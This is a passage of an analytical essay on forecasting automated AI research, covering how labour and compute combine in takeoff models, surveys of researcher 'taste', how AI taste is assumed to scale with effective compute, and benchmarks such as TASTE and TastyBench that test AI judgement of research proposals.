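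The commenter's other thought experiment, which is harder to answer, involves a company with OpenAI's chips whose employees think ten times as slowly and whose best researcher is only as good as OpenAI's median technical employee. If this company would make progress at about a tenth of OpenAI's pace, a company with faster and better employees than OpenAI's should speed up by a similar factor. Otherwise the returns to labour would have to run out at almost exactly the level of today's staff. Davidson said this was probably the strongest argument against the near-frontier version, though he thought a defender could insist that the slow company would have no use for more chips.

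This objection applies less to the AI Futures Model, because it doesn't fix the weights at one half. In the worked example, 1% more experiment compute initially raises throughput by about 0.41%, and 1% more coding labour raises it by about 0.19%. But these figures still depend on guesses about where companies stand now, and if those are wrong, the predicted gains from AI labour will be too.

### Compute alone, or no ceiling

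Some forecasters avoid estimating ρ by choosing one of the extremes. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* leaves out labour, and Whitfill and his co-authors acknowledge that this rules out an intelligence explosion from software alone. In their model, if OpenAI's compute spending follows the company's own projections, AI reaches 80% reliability on month-long tasks seven years later than under a simple extrapolation of the trend.

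In the paper's appendix, which adds human labour to the model, halving the growth of compute cuts the growth of time horizon by about 45% instead of 50%. The results are close because OpenAI's staff grows only 1.6-fold a year in the calculation, much more slowly than its compute. This finding would not carry over to a sudden supply of millions of AI workers. The historical trend also can't show that labour is unimportant, since compute and staff both grew throughout the period.

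Kwa, who built METR's simpler timelines model, combined labour and compute in it with a Cobb-Douglas function. This is the CES function with ρ at exactly zero, and it puts no ceiling on progress when only one input grows. Lifland had told him that the AI Futures Model doesn't use this form because it implies that unlimited compute with a fixed workforce would give unlimited progress. Kwa doesn't find that so implausible. He guesses that people with infinite compute would reach superintelligence within days or weeks, and might then take months to develop algorithms that would otherwise take billions of years.

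His practical reply is more persuasive. He expects the ratio of effective labour to compute to change only 10- to 100-fold in the period he models. The choice between a ρ of −0.155 and Cobb-Douglas matters much more beyond that range. In the worked example, ten times the effective labour gives a throughput of 2.1 with a ρ of −0.155 and 2.4 with Cobb-Douglas. A hundred times the labour gives 3.9 and 5.5, and a thousand times gives 6 and 13.

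The weight on labour matters at least as much as whether there is a ceiling. Kwa gives labour between 12% and 35% of the combined weight, so 900 times as many workers would raise research output between 2-fold and 11-fold. In the worked example, which includes a ceiling, 900 times as many coders raise throughput 2.9-fold, which is near the bottom of that range.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models the compute that runs AI researchers but leaves out the compute they need for experiments. It sets the elasticity of substitution at 0.61, and uncertainty about this value explains only 2% of the uncertainty over whether an intelligence explosion occurs. That result has no bearing on whether a shortage of experiment compute would stop the AI researchers.

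### What the code figures from AI companies can show

By 2026, AI companies had some experience of adding a lot of coding labour to a limited supply of chips. Anthropic reported in June that its AI model, Claude, wrote over 80% of the code the company merged in May. Cunningham and colleagues report that, by Anthropic's count, each engineer merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.

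These numbers are weak evidence about throughput. In the worked example, throughput would rise to 1.4 times its starting value if eight times the code meant eight times as many coders, and would double if it meant coders working eight times as fast. Even if Claude could do 80% of all coding tasks in unlimited quantity, which is a much stronger claim than writing 80% of the code, throughput would be only about 1.5 times as high. So AI can write most of a company's code without doubling the company's pace of research, and the absence of a doubling would not refute the model.

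It also wouldn't show how scarce compute is. With a Cobb-Douglas function and the same weights, eight times as many coders would give a throughput of 1.5 instead of 1.4, which is too small a difference to detect in a company's results. As METR has argued, much of the extra code may also have little value.

A measured speedup would be just as hard to interpret, because companies keep buying chips. The world's stock of AI computing power has been growing about 3.3-fold a year. In the worked example, if a company's experiment compute grew that fast, its throughput would rise 1.6-fold in a year with no help from AI.

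Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive, but Cunningham and colleagues think this self-reported figure is very likely too high. They calculate that even if it were right, research productivity would have risen by about 9% for each point on Epoch's index of AI capabilities, less than the 15% they think is needed for a self-sustaining acceleration.

How companies divide their chips may be better evidence of how much limited compute holds research back. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to running AI coders had grown a hundredfold in six months. Those chips could have run experiments, so OpenAI evidently judged the extra labour to be worth more than the experiments, at least for the chips it moved. But the share may have started close to zero, so it could still be small.

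Cunningham and colleagues call the existing findings on how well labour and compute substitute for each other inconclusive, and suggest how companies could improve on them. A company could give its research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and experiment compute. Varying AI labour instead of human labour would save money. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both doubled.

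## How much researchers differ in choosing experiments

Limited compute restricts how much extra coders can add, but a company can still learn more from each experiment it runs. How much more depends partly on how far its best researchers are ahead of its typical ones, because an AI that matched the best could choose every experiment. The AI 2027 and AI Futures Model forecasters have asked two small groups of people about this gap.

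### What taste measures

Kokotajlo and Lifland sum up research taste as how fast someone learns from experiments. The AI Futures Model scores it relative to the median researcher at the leading AI company, so someone with a score of 2 makes as much progress with 50 experiments as the median researcher does with 100. Because the scores are ratios, nobody has to work out how much progress a single experiment brings.

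Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that the median researcher at a leading company has at least three times the taste of the median AI researcher worldwide, and possibly ten times. Scores measured against the company's median depend on whom it employs. If it hired a thousand weaker researchers, its median would fall and its best researcher's score would rise, even though that researcher's taste hadn't changed. The milestone definitions avoid this problem by referring to a present-day company.

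A single score also combines skills that a researcher can have separately. The essay *You can't skip exploration* divides research into how many experiments are run, how well they are chosen, and how much general insight the researcher draws from each one. The AI Futures Model counts the last two together as taste. That works as long as only the total matters. But someone can be good at designing experiments and bad at interpreting them, and a company could pair that person with a colleague who has the opposite strengths. Averaging their two scores would not capture the benefit of pairing them.

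A commenter on *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* objected to treating taste as a general ability. The commenter described it as a learned sense of which experiments will be informative. People acquire it by watching experiments succeed and fail, or by learning from others who have, and it goes out of date as the field moves to larger models and different data. If this is right, the gap between the best and the median researcher doesn't reflect a fixed difference between people. Today's best researcher might be ordinary after a change of methods, at least until they had seen enough experiments of the new kind.

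### The first survey

Between November 2024 and March 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland surveyed friends who were current or former researchers or engineers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They asked how much faster research would go if everyone in the company were as good as its best person than if everyone were as good as its median person. The median of the eight answers was 6.25 times faster. Kokotajlo and Lifland had guessed 4 before they saw the answers. For experiment selection alone, the median answer was 3.25 times faster.

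If the two parts multiply, better engineering accounts for the remaining factor of about 1.9. That is a large gain to get from faster coding on the same chips. In the worked example of throughput, coders would have to be about seven times as fast to achieve it. The 1.9 is only a rough figure, though, because the medians of two sets of answers don't have to multiply exactly.

The eight respondents were friends of the forecasters, not a random sample of AI researchers, and they may share the forecasters' view of what matters in research. The median of eight answers is halfway between the fourth and fifth, so one different respondent could have moved it noticeably.

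The question is also hard to answer because nobody has worked at a company where every colleague is as good as the best one, or at a large AI company with no exceptional people. Some respondents may have taken "the best" to mean the best of thirty close colleagues, and others the best of a thousand employees, who is probably more exceptional.

A company where everyone is as good as the best researcher is also different from one that employs a thousand copies of that researcher. Copies share the same blind spots, and Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that this lack of diversity could slow research by anything from 5% to nearly three quarters. The survey's answers describe the first kind of company, but a company that runs many copies of one AI system might be more like the second.

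### A lognormal distribution

The survey gives a single ratio, but modelling a whole company also requires an estimate of how many researchers fall in between. According to a reader's summary in the comments on *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, the December 2025 version assumes that taste is lognormally distributed, with the 99.9th percentile at 3.7 times the median. In a company of 1,000 researchers, that percentile is roughly the best researcher.

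"Lognormal" means that the logarithm of taste follows a bell curve, so each standard deviation above the median multiplies taste by the same factor. The 99.9th percentile, where taste is 3.7 times the median, is about 3.1 standard deviations above the median, so the factor is 3.7^(1/3.1), or about 1.53.

| Percentile | Standard deviations from the median | Taste |
|---|---|---|
| 10th | −1.28 | 0.58 |
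| 25th | −0.67 | 0.75 |
| 50th | 0 | 1.00 |
| 84th | 1.00 | 1.53 |
| 90th | 1.28 | 1.72 |
| 99th | 2.33 | 2.68 |
| 99.9th | 3.09 | 3.70 |

Most researchers are fairly close together on this scale. Four out of five have a taste value between 0.58 and 1.72, and only about one in a hundred exceeds 2.7.

Average taste is slightly above the median because the best researchers are further above 1 than the worst are below it. For a lognormal distribution with a median of 1, the mean is e^(σ²/2), where σ is the standard deviation of the logarithm of taste. Here σ is the natural logarithm of 1.53, or 0.42, so the mean is about 1.09. If everyone at the company matched the top researcher, average taste would rise from 1.09 to 3.7, a factor of about 3.4.

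If throughput stayed the same, research effort would also rise 3.4-fold. In the worked example of throughput, a company would need about 3,000 times as many coders to get the same increase on its existing chips.

The result depends heavily on the ratio of 3.7 between the best researchers and the median. If the ratio were 2, matching the best researchers would give a gain of 1.95. With the first survey's ratio of 3.25, the gain would be 3.0. The same reader lists this ratio, along with the speedup from unlimited coders, among the values that could greatly delay superintelligence.

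### Testing the shape with twelve more answers

A later survey of 12 people is relevant to the shape of the distribution. One of the model's developers described its results in the comments on *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* and advised taking them "with a huge grain of salt".

If taste is lognormal, each additional standard deviation should multiply it by the same factor. To test this, the developer used the survey answers to calculate how much taste rises per standard deviation between the 90th percentile and the top researcher, then divided this by the rise per standard deviation between the median and the top researcher. A lognormal distribution would give a ratio of 1. The median ratio in the survey was 1.01 assuming respondents were thinking of a population of 1,000 researchers, and 0.95 assuming a population of 100.

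These results fit a lognormal distribution, but they rule out few others. Suppose each standard deviation added a fixed amount of taste instead of multiplying it, with the top researcher still at 3.7. If the developer compared the multipliers directly, the ratio would be about 0.89 for 1,000 researchers and 0.83 for 100. We can hardly distinguish 0.95 from 0.89 using twelve people's guesses. The answers could also fit a lognormal distribution because people who find a question like this hard tend to think in round multiples, whatever the true distribution is.

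Population size also affects how much each standard deviation multiplies taste. In a company of 100, the best researcher is only about 2.3 standard deviations above the median, so if that researcher's taste is 3.7, each standard deviation multiplies taste by 1.75 instead of 1.53. The gain from matching the best researcher falls only slightly, from 3.4 to 3.2. The larger multiplier becomes important above the human range, where the model continues to measure AI taste in human standard deviations.

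These comparisons also don't test the lower half of the distribution. A lognormal curve puts the worst researcher in a thousand at 0.27, which is proportionally as far below the median as the best is above it. In April 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland used a lognormal distribution for overall research ability but doubted its lower half, because companies try not to hire anyone below a certain standard. They got the same impression from salaries, because the lowest is much closer to the median than the highest is. They didn't have time to address the problem.

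If the company raised everyone in the bottom quarter to the 25th percentile, its mean would rise only from 1.09 to 1.13, and the gain from matching the top would fall only from 3.4 to 3.3.

### From individual taste to a company's taste

The way the model combines researchers' taste matters far more. It uses a simple average, as if each researcher chose an equal share of the experiments and ignored everyone else's opinion.

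In real companies, a few people decide what many others work on. A commenter on *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* thought that the top 0.3% of researchers probably contribute more than 0.3% times 3.7 to a company's taste, because they can set research directions. In a company of 1,000, this group is three people. If the company's taste is the plain mean of its researchers' taste, these three supply about 1% of it. Few research directors would believe that losing all three would lower the company's taste by only 0.7%, as the plain mean implies.

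A simple alternative is to weight researchers by the share of experiments they direct. For example, researchers with a taste of 3.7 might direct some of the company's experiments, while researchers with the ordinary average of 1.09 direct the rest.

| Share of experiments directed by top researchers | Company's taste | Gain if everyone matched the top |
|---|---|---|
| Almost none (plain mean) | 1.09 | 3.4 |
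| 10% | 1.35 | 2.7 |
| One third | 1.96 | 1.9 |
| Half | 2.40 | 1.5 |

The more a company already relies on its best people, the less it gains when everyone becomes as good as they are. An AI that matches the top researcher would then speed up research less than the model predicts, even if the survey respondents were right about how much individuals differ.

The forecasters' earlier judgement was closer to the lower rows of this table. In AI 2027, Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated that replacing a company's actual staff with only its best researchers would capture half of the gain from replacing all-median staff with all-best staff. They meant half in multiplicative terms, so they took the square root of 6.25 and got 2.5. Applying the same step to a ratio of 3.7 gives a gain of 1.9, as in the table when top researchers direct a third of the experiments. Taking the plain mean instead raises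 the estimated gain to 3.4.

Top researchers can direct only so much work. A research leader who oversees forty projects can't think about each as carefully as about one, so the average quality of those decisions is presumably below 3.7. Much of taste also consists of small decisions that the person running the experiment has to make, such as which odd result to follow up. The right figure is probably between the plain mean and the figure for a company run entirely by its best people, but the surveys didn't cover this.

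One of the developers replied to the commenter that the team had meant to replace the mean but ran out of time. A more faithful version would be complicated, because it would need a separate budget of experiment compute for each person and each AI system. The developer added that the model doesn't really represent how human and AI taste could complement each other. A human researcher who spots only the mistakes that an AI system misses could be worth keeping even with a much lower score.

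One way to include such details would be to simulate the experiments themselves. Kokotajlo and Lifland mention a model that Lifland programmed in early 2024, with a pool of possible experiments that differ in value and in how long they take to implement. They thought the approach was promising but hadn't found time to explore it in detail.

### What pay and publications can show

Kokotajlo and Lifland cite high pay for top researchers as one reason to expect large differences in taste. Epoch AI's *Economics of superstar AI researchers* puts annual pay at around $50,000 for a postdoctoral researcher and more than $30 million for a superstar, with the top figure taken from news reports. The ratio is about 600, compared with 3.7 in the AI Futures Model. Epoch AI says the "naive explanation" is that some researchers are simply far better than others, perhaps because they have excellent taste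 in designing algorithms and experiments.

A researcher's pay isn't a measure of their taste, because even a small improvement is worth a lot when it applies to a large budget. Suppose a company spends $1 billion a year on experiments and hires someone whose advice makes all of them 3% more productive. If the research is worth what it costs, that person adds $30 million in value a year. Companies may also pay to keep a researcher away from a competitor, or to learn how a competitor trains its models.

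The same arithmetic counts against using the plain mean of researchers' taste. In a company of 1,000, replacing a median researcher with one whose taste is 3.7 raises the mean by about 0.25%, which is worth $2.5 million on a budget of $1 billion. To justify paying the new researcher $30 million, the company would have to spend about $12 billion a year on experiments, or the researcher would have to improve other people's experiments too. Very high pay is therefore better evidence that influence is concentrated in a few researchers than that individual taste varies by any particular amount.

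Publication and citation records are less subjective than surveys and cover many more scientists. But a scientist's total output reflects both how many experiments they could run and how well they chose them, so an estimate of taste based on it would also include throughput. Citations per paper measure taste more closely, but they also depend on luck, the size of the field and the authors' fame. Luck makes the spread between papers wider than the spread in lasting skill between scientists, so an estimate of taste would have to remove its effect.

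Even a good estimate for scientists in general might not fit a leading AI company. The company has already selected its researchers, which narrows the differences between them, and it may never publish much of their best work. A ratio of 3.7 between the best and the median researcher could be too high or too low for such a group, and we couldn't tell which from citation counts alone.

A direct test would be to give several researchers the same problem and the same experiment compute, then compare how far they got. Everyone would need equally good coding help, so that faster programmers didn't appear to have better taste. Each researcher would also need to work on many problems, since a single success could be luck. The ability to choose a research direction would take the longest to test, because the results can take months.

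## How AI skill at choosing experiments is assumed to grow

The AI Futures Model measures the taste of AI systems and of the company's researchers on the same scale. It sets an AI's taste at the point when AI automates coding, then raises it as effective compute grows. The scale continues past the best human researcher, whose taste is 3.7 times the median.

### From standard deviations to a power law

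Let z be the number of standard deviations between an AI's taste and the median researcher's, with negative values for an AI below the median. The model assumes that every tenfold increase in effective compute adds the same number of standard deviations, k:

z = starting z + k × log₁₀(growth in effective compute)

As with human researchers, each standard deviation multiplies taste by about 1.53. Every tenfold increase in effective compute therefore multiplies taste by 1.53^k, which makes taste a power of effective compute:

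taste = starting taste × (growth in effective compute)^m, where m ≈ 0.184 × k

Lifland's median settings in December 2025 imply an m of about 0.248. The developers use this value to calculate how long successive doublings of AI R&D uplift take. With the best researcher's taste at 3.7, it corresponds to a k of about 1.35. At this m, ten times the effective compute multiplies an AI's taste by 1.77, and twice the effective compute raises it by 19%.

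### The starting level

An AI that can do all of a company's coding will also have some ability to choose experiments, but nobody knows how much. In the AI 2027 scenario, a system almost as good as the top human experts at research engineering chooses experiments only as well as a 25th-percentile scientist at its company. With Kokotajlo's December 2025 settings, AI matches the company's median researcher at choosing experiments when it makes coding about ten times as fast, a result he thought sounded about right.

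Kokotajlo was less happy with how the model arrives at this. The developers pick a time horizon and guess how skilled an AI with that horizon would be at choosing experiments. He would rather start from measurements of how much AI speeds up coding, and guesses that skill at choosing experiments should begin to improve significantly once AI agents make coding ten or a hundred times as fast. No such series of measurements existed when he wrote.

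The guess about the AI's starting skill greatly affects the estimate of how much effective compute it needs to match the best researcher. If skill rises by 1.35 standard deviations per tenfold increase in effective compute, an AI that starts at the median needs about 200 times as much, one that starts at the 25th percentile about 620 times, and one that starts at the 10th percentile about 1,700 times.

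### Replacing researchers from the bottom up

In the model, AI systems replace every researcher whose taste they surpass. The company's taste is then the average over the remaining researchers and the AI systems that replaced the others. Without AI, this average is 1.09.

Suppose an AI starts at the 25th percentile and improves at the implied rate.

| Growth in effective compute | AI's place among researchers | AI's taste | Company's taste |
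|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25th percentile | 0.75 | 1.13 |
| 3.2-fold | 50th percentile | 1.00 | 1.23 |
| 10-fold | 75th percentile | 1.33 | 1.44 |
| 100-fold | 98th percentile | 2.35 | 2.36 |
| 620-fold | 99.9th percentile | 3.70 | 3.70 |

The company gains little at first. When the AI matches the median researcher and has replaced half the staff, the company's taste is only 12% higher than without AI, because the people it replaced were not far below the median. The first tenfold increase in effective compute raises the AI's taste by 77% but the company's by only 27%, and the second raises the company's by 65%. From then on, almost every experiment depends on the AI's judgement, and the company's taste rises as fast as the AI's.

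The slow start would last longer at a company where a few people direct much of the work. If researchers with a taste of 3.7 choose half the experiments, an AI at the 75th percentile raises the company's taste by about 7%, compared with 31% under the plain average.

The time this improvement takes depends on how fast effective compute grows. Forethought estimates that it has recently grown roughly tenfold a year, including gains from both chips and software. At that rate, a 620-fold increase takes a little under three years, not counting any speedup from AI.

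### Where the slope comes from

The developers estimated the slope from historical data on how quickly AI systems had moved through the human range on various other measures. This made their forecast more cautious. They say their predicted takeoff is slower than AI 2027's mostly because they estimate that AI taste improves more slowly.

Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* uses the same kind of evidence and reaches a similar estimate of about 1.2 standard deviations per tenfold increase in effective compute, with "huge error bars". GPT-4 used perhaps 10 to 30 times the effective compute of GPT-3.5 and scored 0.5 standard deviations higher on the SAT, 1.2 higher on the LSAT and 1.4 higher on the verbal part of the GRE. OpenAI's later models o1-preview, o1 and o3 each scored about one standard deviation higher than the model before it in competitive programming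 and competition mathematics, and each step probably took about ten times the compute.

Other comparisons suggest a steeper slope. Redwood Research uses the training of the Go program AlphaGo Zero to estimate 2 to 4 standard deviations per tenfold increase, though perhaps only 1 if the program isn't allowed to search ahead during play. The correlation between human brain size and IQ suggests 2 to 6.

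These comparisons use standard deviations from different groups of people, and one standard deviation among everyone who takes the SAT may not be the same improvement as one among researchers at a leading AI company. Redwood Research acknowledges mixing populations but expects this to matter little compared with the other errors. In its illustration, a company's best few researchers are about three standard deviations above the company's median employee, where the standard deviation is that of a field of two million people. The AI Futures Model has almost the same gap, 3.1, so the two slopes are roughly comparable.

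Their agreement is still weak support, because both rely on AI's record at tasks with clear scores, and Lifland commented on the essay before it was published. Exams and programming contests have checkable answers to train on, which research taste mostly lacks. The record of how fast AI crossed the human range also includes only skills at which AI has already crossed it or is well on the way. The lack of checkable answers and this selection effect both make the estimated slope more likely to be too high than too low.

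The constant slope is also an assumption. In April 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland gave a 25% chance that automating research after coding would mainly take new training environments that need no more compute than those for coding. They gave a 30% chance that training the missing skills would take much more compute, and a 30% chance that it would take new scientific ideas, such as methods that learn from less data. A fixed gain per tenfold increase fits the case where compute is the obstacle. If environments or ideas are missing, taste might stay flat through several tenfold increases and then jump.

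Redwood Research also expects its standard-deviation model to predict progress that is too fast near the top of the human range, given how long AI systems have historically taken to get through it. It finds rank within a profession a better guide there, and has each tenfold increase in effective compute improving an AI's rank about 20-fold, for instance from 1,000th to 50th. Above the human range, it thinks a model based on rank predicts progress that is too slow.

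Errors in the slope have large effects because the slope determines an exponent. Going from the 25th percentile to the best researcher takes 620 times the effective compute at the assumed slope, about 380,000 times if the slope is half as steep, and 25 times if it is twice as steep. In the developers' sensitivity analysis, the time from automated coder to superintelligence depends strongly on the slope.

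A company could measure the slope directly. Redwood Research suggests timing how long AI takes to get from the level of the median employee to that of the best few. If this took one year, during which AI made progress three times as fast as before, the gap would equal three years of ordinary progress. Another five years' worth of ordinary progress would then improve AI by about 1.7 times that gap. But the company could complete this measurement only once AI had matched the best researchers.

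### Beyond the best human

The model's next milestone is the superintelligent AI researcher, which is twice as far above the best researcher as the best is above the median. It is therefore three times as far above the median as the best researcher is, or about nine standard deviations, and has a taste of 3.7³, or about 50. At the implied slope, reaching that level from the best researcher's takes another 38,000-fold increase in effective compute.

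Kwa doubted this step, saying he had no idea whether someone nine standard deviations above the median would find research ideas 50 times better. One of the developers replied that limits on taste make its growth in the model slower than exponential, and that an exponential is a good approximation around the human range. The developer cited the survey of 12 people described in the previous section. This reply defends the curve within the human range, but Kwa was asking about a level three times as far from the median as the best researcher.

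The extrapolation assumes that more effective compute keeps making AI more skilled, relative to the spread of skill among people, and that each extra standard deviation of skill keeps multiplying the value of an experiment by 1.53. Go supports the first assumption, since Redwood Research thinks that the best Go program anyone could now train would easily beat the best player from a billion Earths. It isn't evidence for the second, because winning every game doesn't show how much more a researcher of comparable skill would learn from a training run.

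On the second claim, Redwood Research notes that the best AI researchers seem to be much better than the median, so returns show no sign of running out at the top of the human range. It still finds it plausible that returns fall sharply just above that range.

They could also increase. A commenter argued to Davidson that an AI smarter than any previous researcher would find many ideas that are easy for it but that no one else could have found. Davidson thought this could be tested among people by comparing the best researcher with the tenth best. If being first to reach new ideas matters, the gap between them should be surprisingly large, and surveys that compare the best with the median would miss it.

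### The ceiling on taste

Taste, or skill at choosing experiments, can't grow without limit, because a single experiment can yield only so much information. An AI with 1,000 times the taste of the best researcher would learn as much from one experiment as that researcher does from a thousand.

One argument for assuming so much headroom comes from a rule of thumb inspired by Lindy's law, which says that a trend will probably last about as long again as it already has. The AI Futures Model's developers use this rule to justify extrapolating benchmark results. Applied to taste, it would suggest that AI keeps improving well after it passes people, because the human range is only a small part of the total range of improvement. The rule is a reasonable default when nothing is known about the limit, but it doesn't establish whether the headroom is 100 or 10,000.

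Forethought tries to estimate a limit for the efficiency of AI software as a whole by adding up separate sources of improvement. It starts by estimating that a human's lifetime learning takes about 10²⁴ operations, while training an AI that automates research might take 10²⁸. It then adds possible improvements on human learning, such as more and better data. In total, efficiency could rise tenfold 6 to 16 times after research is automated. With an m of 0.248, these gains would multiply taste by between 30 and 9,000. A 1,000-fold rise in taste would need about 12 tenfold gains in efficiency, which is in the upper half of the range.

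A critic of Forethought's estimate asked why it put one component, fundamental improvements to the brain's learning algorithm, at 3- to 30-fold and not at 300-fold or 3 million-fold. Davidson agreed that this component was "especially ungrounded" and that the true uncertainty was much wider than in his simulations. He said the list as a whole was still informative, because it could have contained no large improvements but contained several.

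The exact ceiling on taste matters little until AI is far above human level. Forethought assumes that the returns to research fall by an equal amount with each doubling of software, reaching zero at the limit. Suppose the slope of taste falls in the same way, from its full value at the best researcher's level to zero at the ceiling. With no ceiling, an AI needs 4.6 tenfold increases in effective compute to go from the best researcher's level to that of a superintelligent AI researcher. It needs 5.8 if the ceiling is 1,000 times above the best researcher, and 6.8 if the ceiling is 100 times above. Over this range, the ceiling matters much less than the uncertainty about the slope that changed 620-fold to 25-fold or 380,000-fold.

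### Counting better AI as more workers

Forethought measures an improvement in an AI's quality by the number of extra copies that would be equally useful, so it doesn't need a separate scale for taste. Its model counts a doubling of training efficiency as about two doublings of the number of workers. This is a compromise between estimates of 1.7 doublings from small machine learning experiments and 2.5 from studies of human productivity.

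Davidson explains the conversion with an example in which making researchers one standard deviation better is worth tripling their number, and makes progress 1.5 times as fast. He assumes that every further standard deviation does the same, so nine would be worth about 20,000 times as many researchers and make progress 38 times as fast. He concedes that perhaps no number of average people could match a genius, but thinks the conversion still works as long as each step up in quality keeps helping as much as the last.

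So Kwa's doubt also applies to the parallel-worker approach. Its factor of 38 for nine standard deviations is close to the AI Futures Model's 50, and both come from repeating a step measured among people. The two approaches differ more in how they treat scarce compute. In the worked example of throughput, counting better AI as extra coders would subject quality to the ceiling of 20, which doesn't apply to taste. Forethought's formula has no such ceiling, so the choice of unit matters less there.

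Davidson has also checked his conversion against the researcher survey in AI 2027. His settings implied that a tenfold increase in effective compute would make research four times as fast. When he combined the survey with Redwood Research's estimate of how much compute it takes to improve on human experts, he at first got a speedup of only 1.5 times. Another commenter pointed out that he had used the speedup from replacing a company's actual staff with the best researchers (2.5 times), when he needed the speedup from replacing an all-median staff (6.25 times). This is because when an AI improves from the median to the best, the company's whole research staff improves with it. With this correction, the result is 2.2 times.

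We can reconstruct the arithmetic from Redwood Research's 20-fold improvement in rank. If a company's median researcher is about the 1,000th best in the world, as Forethought assumes, a 20-fold improvement covers 43% of the distance to the top on a logarithmic scale. Raising 6.25 to the power of 0.43 gives 2.2.

The commenter thought 4 was still within the plausible range. Davidson noted that in Redwood Research's estimate, only part of the tenfold increase goes to quality. The rest goes to running three times as many copies, each 1.25 times as fast. With Forethought's median values for the returns to more and faster workers, the extra copies and speed raise 2.2 to about 3.4, which removes most of the disagreement.

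None of these figures should go into the AI Futures Model as the effect of taste. The survey's 6.25 includes engineering, which the model counts under throughput. Using the model's ratio for taste alone, 3.7, gives 3.7^0.43, or about 1.8 times per tenfold increase, close to the 1.77 that Lifland's settings imply.

### If coding and taste are one skill

These assumptions treat taste as a skill with its own starting level and rate of growth. That would be wrong if coding and taste are two ends of one spectrum, as Kwa suggested. Kokotajlo and Lifland described something similar in April 2025. A great engineer and a great scientist might share habits of planning and noticing when they are stuck, and differ only in what they know.

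The AI Futures Model allows for a weak link between coding skill and research taste, in that simulation runs with faster progress in one tend to have faster progress in the other. If the two are one skill, though, the starting level of taste also depends on coding ability. An AI that can code for months without help has to make many small research decisions along the way, and would already be good at those.

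In the model, AI replaces whole researchers, starting with the worst. If taste depends on the size of the decision, AI would instead take over small decisions from everyone, including the best researchers, while people still set research directions. The company's taste could then start rising earlier than in the table, but the last gains could take longer because the largest decisions give the slowest feedback.

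METR's simpler timelines model, which merges the two skills, projects 300 to 3,000 times today's research output by 2035 if compute and algorithms keep improving at current rates. It assumes neither full automation nor superhuman taste. A model can therefore forecast very large gains without extending the human taste scale to nine standard deviations, although the AI Futures Model's fastest takeoffs do depend on taste continuing to rise after AI passes the best researcher.

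## Tests of how well AI models judge research

The AI Futures Model's values for AI taste come from guesses and from AI's record at other skills. Several groups have tested research judgement more directly, by having AI models compare proposals, predict results, come up with ideas or run whole projects. The models outperformed researchers in some tests and failed outright in others.

### Choosing between written proposals

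*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether AI models can tell which of two research proposals an experienced researcher would prefer. The benchmark came out of Anthropic's fellowship programme in August 2026 and contains 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety experiments.

Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, wrote the proposals. Ten researchers with six months to four years of AI safety experience scored them from 1 to 5, with four researchers scoring each proposal. The researchers first scored the proposals alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

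Before the discussions, researchers who compared the same two proposals agreed on the better one only 53% of the time, barely above chance. Discussion alone didn't raise this figure. Agreement reached 68% only for judgements in which researchers were highly confident after the discussion. Baig and colleagues kept those judgements, dropped pairs whose scores differed by less than two points, and allowed each proposal in at most ten pairs. Other researchers agreed with about 77% of the remaining labels.

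Filtering out the proposals that researchers disagreed about makes the labels more reliable, but it also removes the hard choices, which a company would still have to make. Many of the disagreements were about substance. In 23% of them the researchers expected different experimental results, and in 21% they weighed importance, feasibility and novelty differently. In another 17%, one researcher had misread the proposal.

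The best of the 19 AI models, Anthropic's Fable 5, chose the researchers' favourite 60% of the time. The others scored between 41% and 59%, which is statistically indistinguishable from guessing. Fable 5's result could also be luck, because the best of 19 models guessing independently would be expected to score about 60% on 92 pairs. When Baig and colleagues asked the models to give their own opinion instead of predicting the researchers', Haiku 4.5, a small model from October 2025, scored 62%.

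There are better signs that Fable 5 has some judgement. Its score rose from 48% at the lowest reasoning effort to 60% at the highest. It also improved when it scored proposals one at a time, and no other model improved in both settings. On the 74 pairs whose proposals addressed different questions, it was right 69% of the time when it could see the questions.

On the 18 pairs whose proposals addressed the same question, it was right only 31% of the time. Models tended to prefer the proposal that answered the question more directly, although they were instructed to judge the research itself. Hiding the question raised the accuracy of five leading models on these pairs by an average of 17 percentage points. Part of the models' poor performance may therefore come from this preference, which better prompts or training could correct.

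The human figure is uncertain too. Four proposals appear in ten pairs each. Without those pairs, researchers agree with the labels about 70% of the time and Fable 5 agrees 62% of the time. A reader of the *TASTE* announcement objected that the researchers had discussed their judgements while the models had not. One of the benchmark's creators agreed it would be fairer to say that models do worse than pairs of researchers who have had a discussion. Another reader estimated that the researchers had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal.

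Choosing between finished proposals is an important part of research taste, but nobody ran the proposed experiments, so we can't tell who was right when a model disagreed with the researchers.

### Predicting how research turns out

Other tests compare a model's choices with what happened later. *TastyBench* (2025), by Mahajan and two colleagues, uses how quickly papers gather citations as a stand-in for how much they helped the field. It covers 38 papers from early 2024 on using reinforcement learning to improve language models at mathematics, coding and reasoning. An AI model summarised each paper's main idea without its results. Other models then chose the more promising idea in each pair, and Mahajan and colleagues compared the resulting ranking with how quickly the papers had gathered citations.

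Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 all did badly, even when told that only citations mattered. Longer summaries hardly helped. When Gemini 2.5 Pro was given each paper's full introduction and methods, which often reveal something about the results, it scored 0.525, where 1 would be a perfect match. Mahajan and colleagues concluded that the models did not have superhuman taste. They couldn't say whether the models were worse than people, because no people took the test.

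Citations have the drawbacks described earlier. The sample also included only papers successful enough to gather at least 20 citations, so the test can't show whether a model would recognise an idea that is going to fail. Companies want good research taste in large part to avoid such ideas.

In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025), Wen and colleagues tested models against experimental results instead. They gave models two ideas for reaching the same research goal and asked which had scored better on a set of benchmarks. OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than chance, even with a tool for finding related papers. But a version of GPT-4.1 that Wen and colleagues had trained on past results was right 77% of the time. On questions about language processing, it scored 64%, compared with 49% for human experts.

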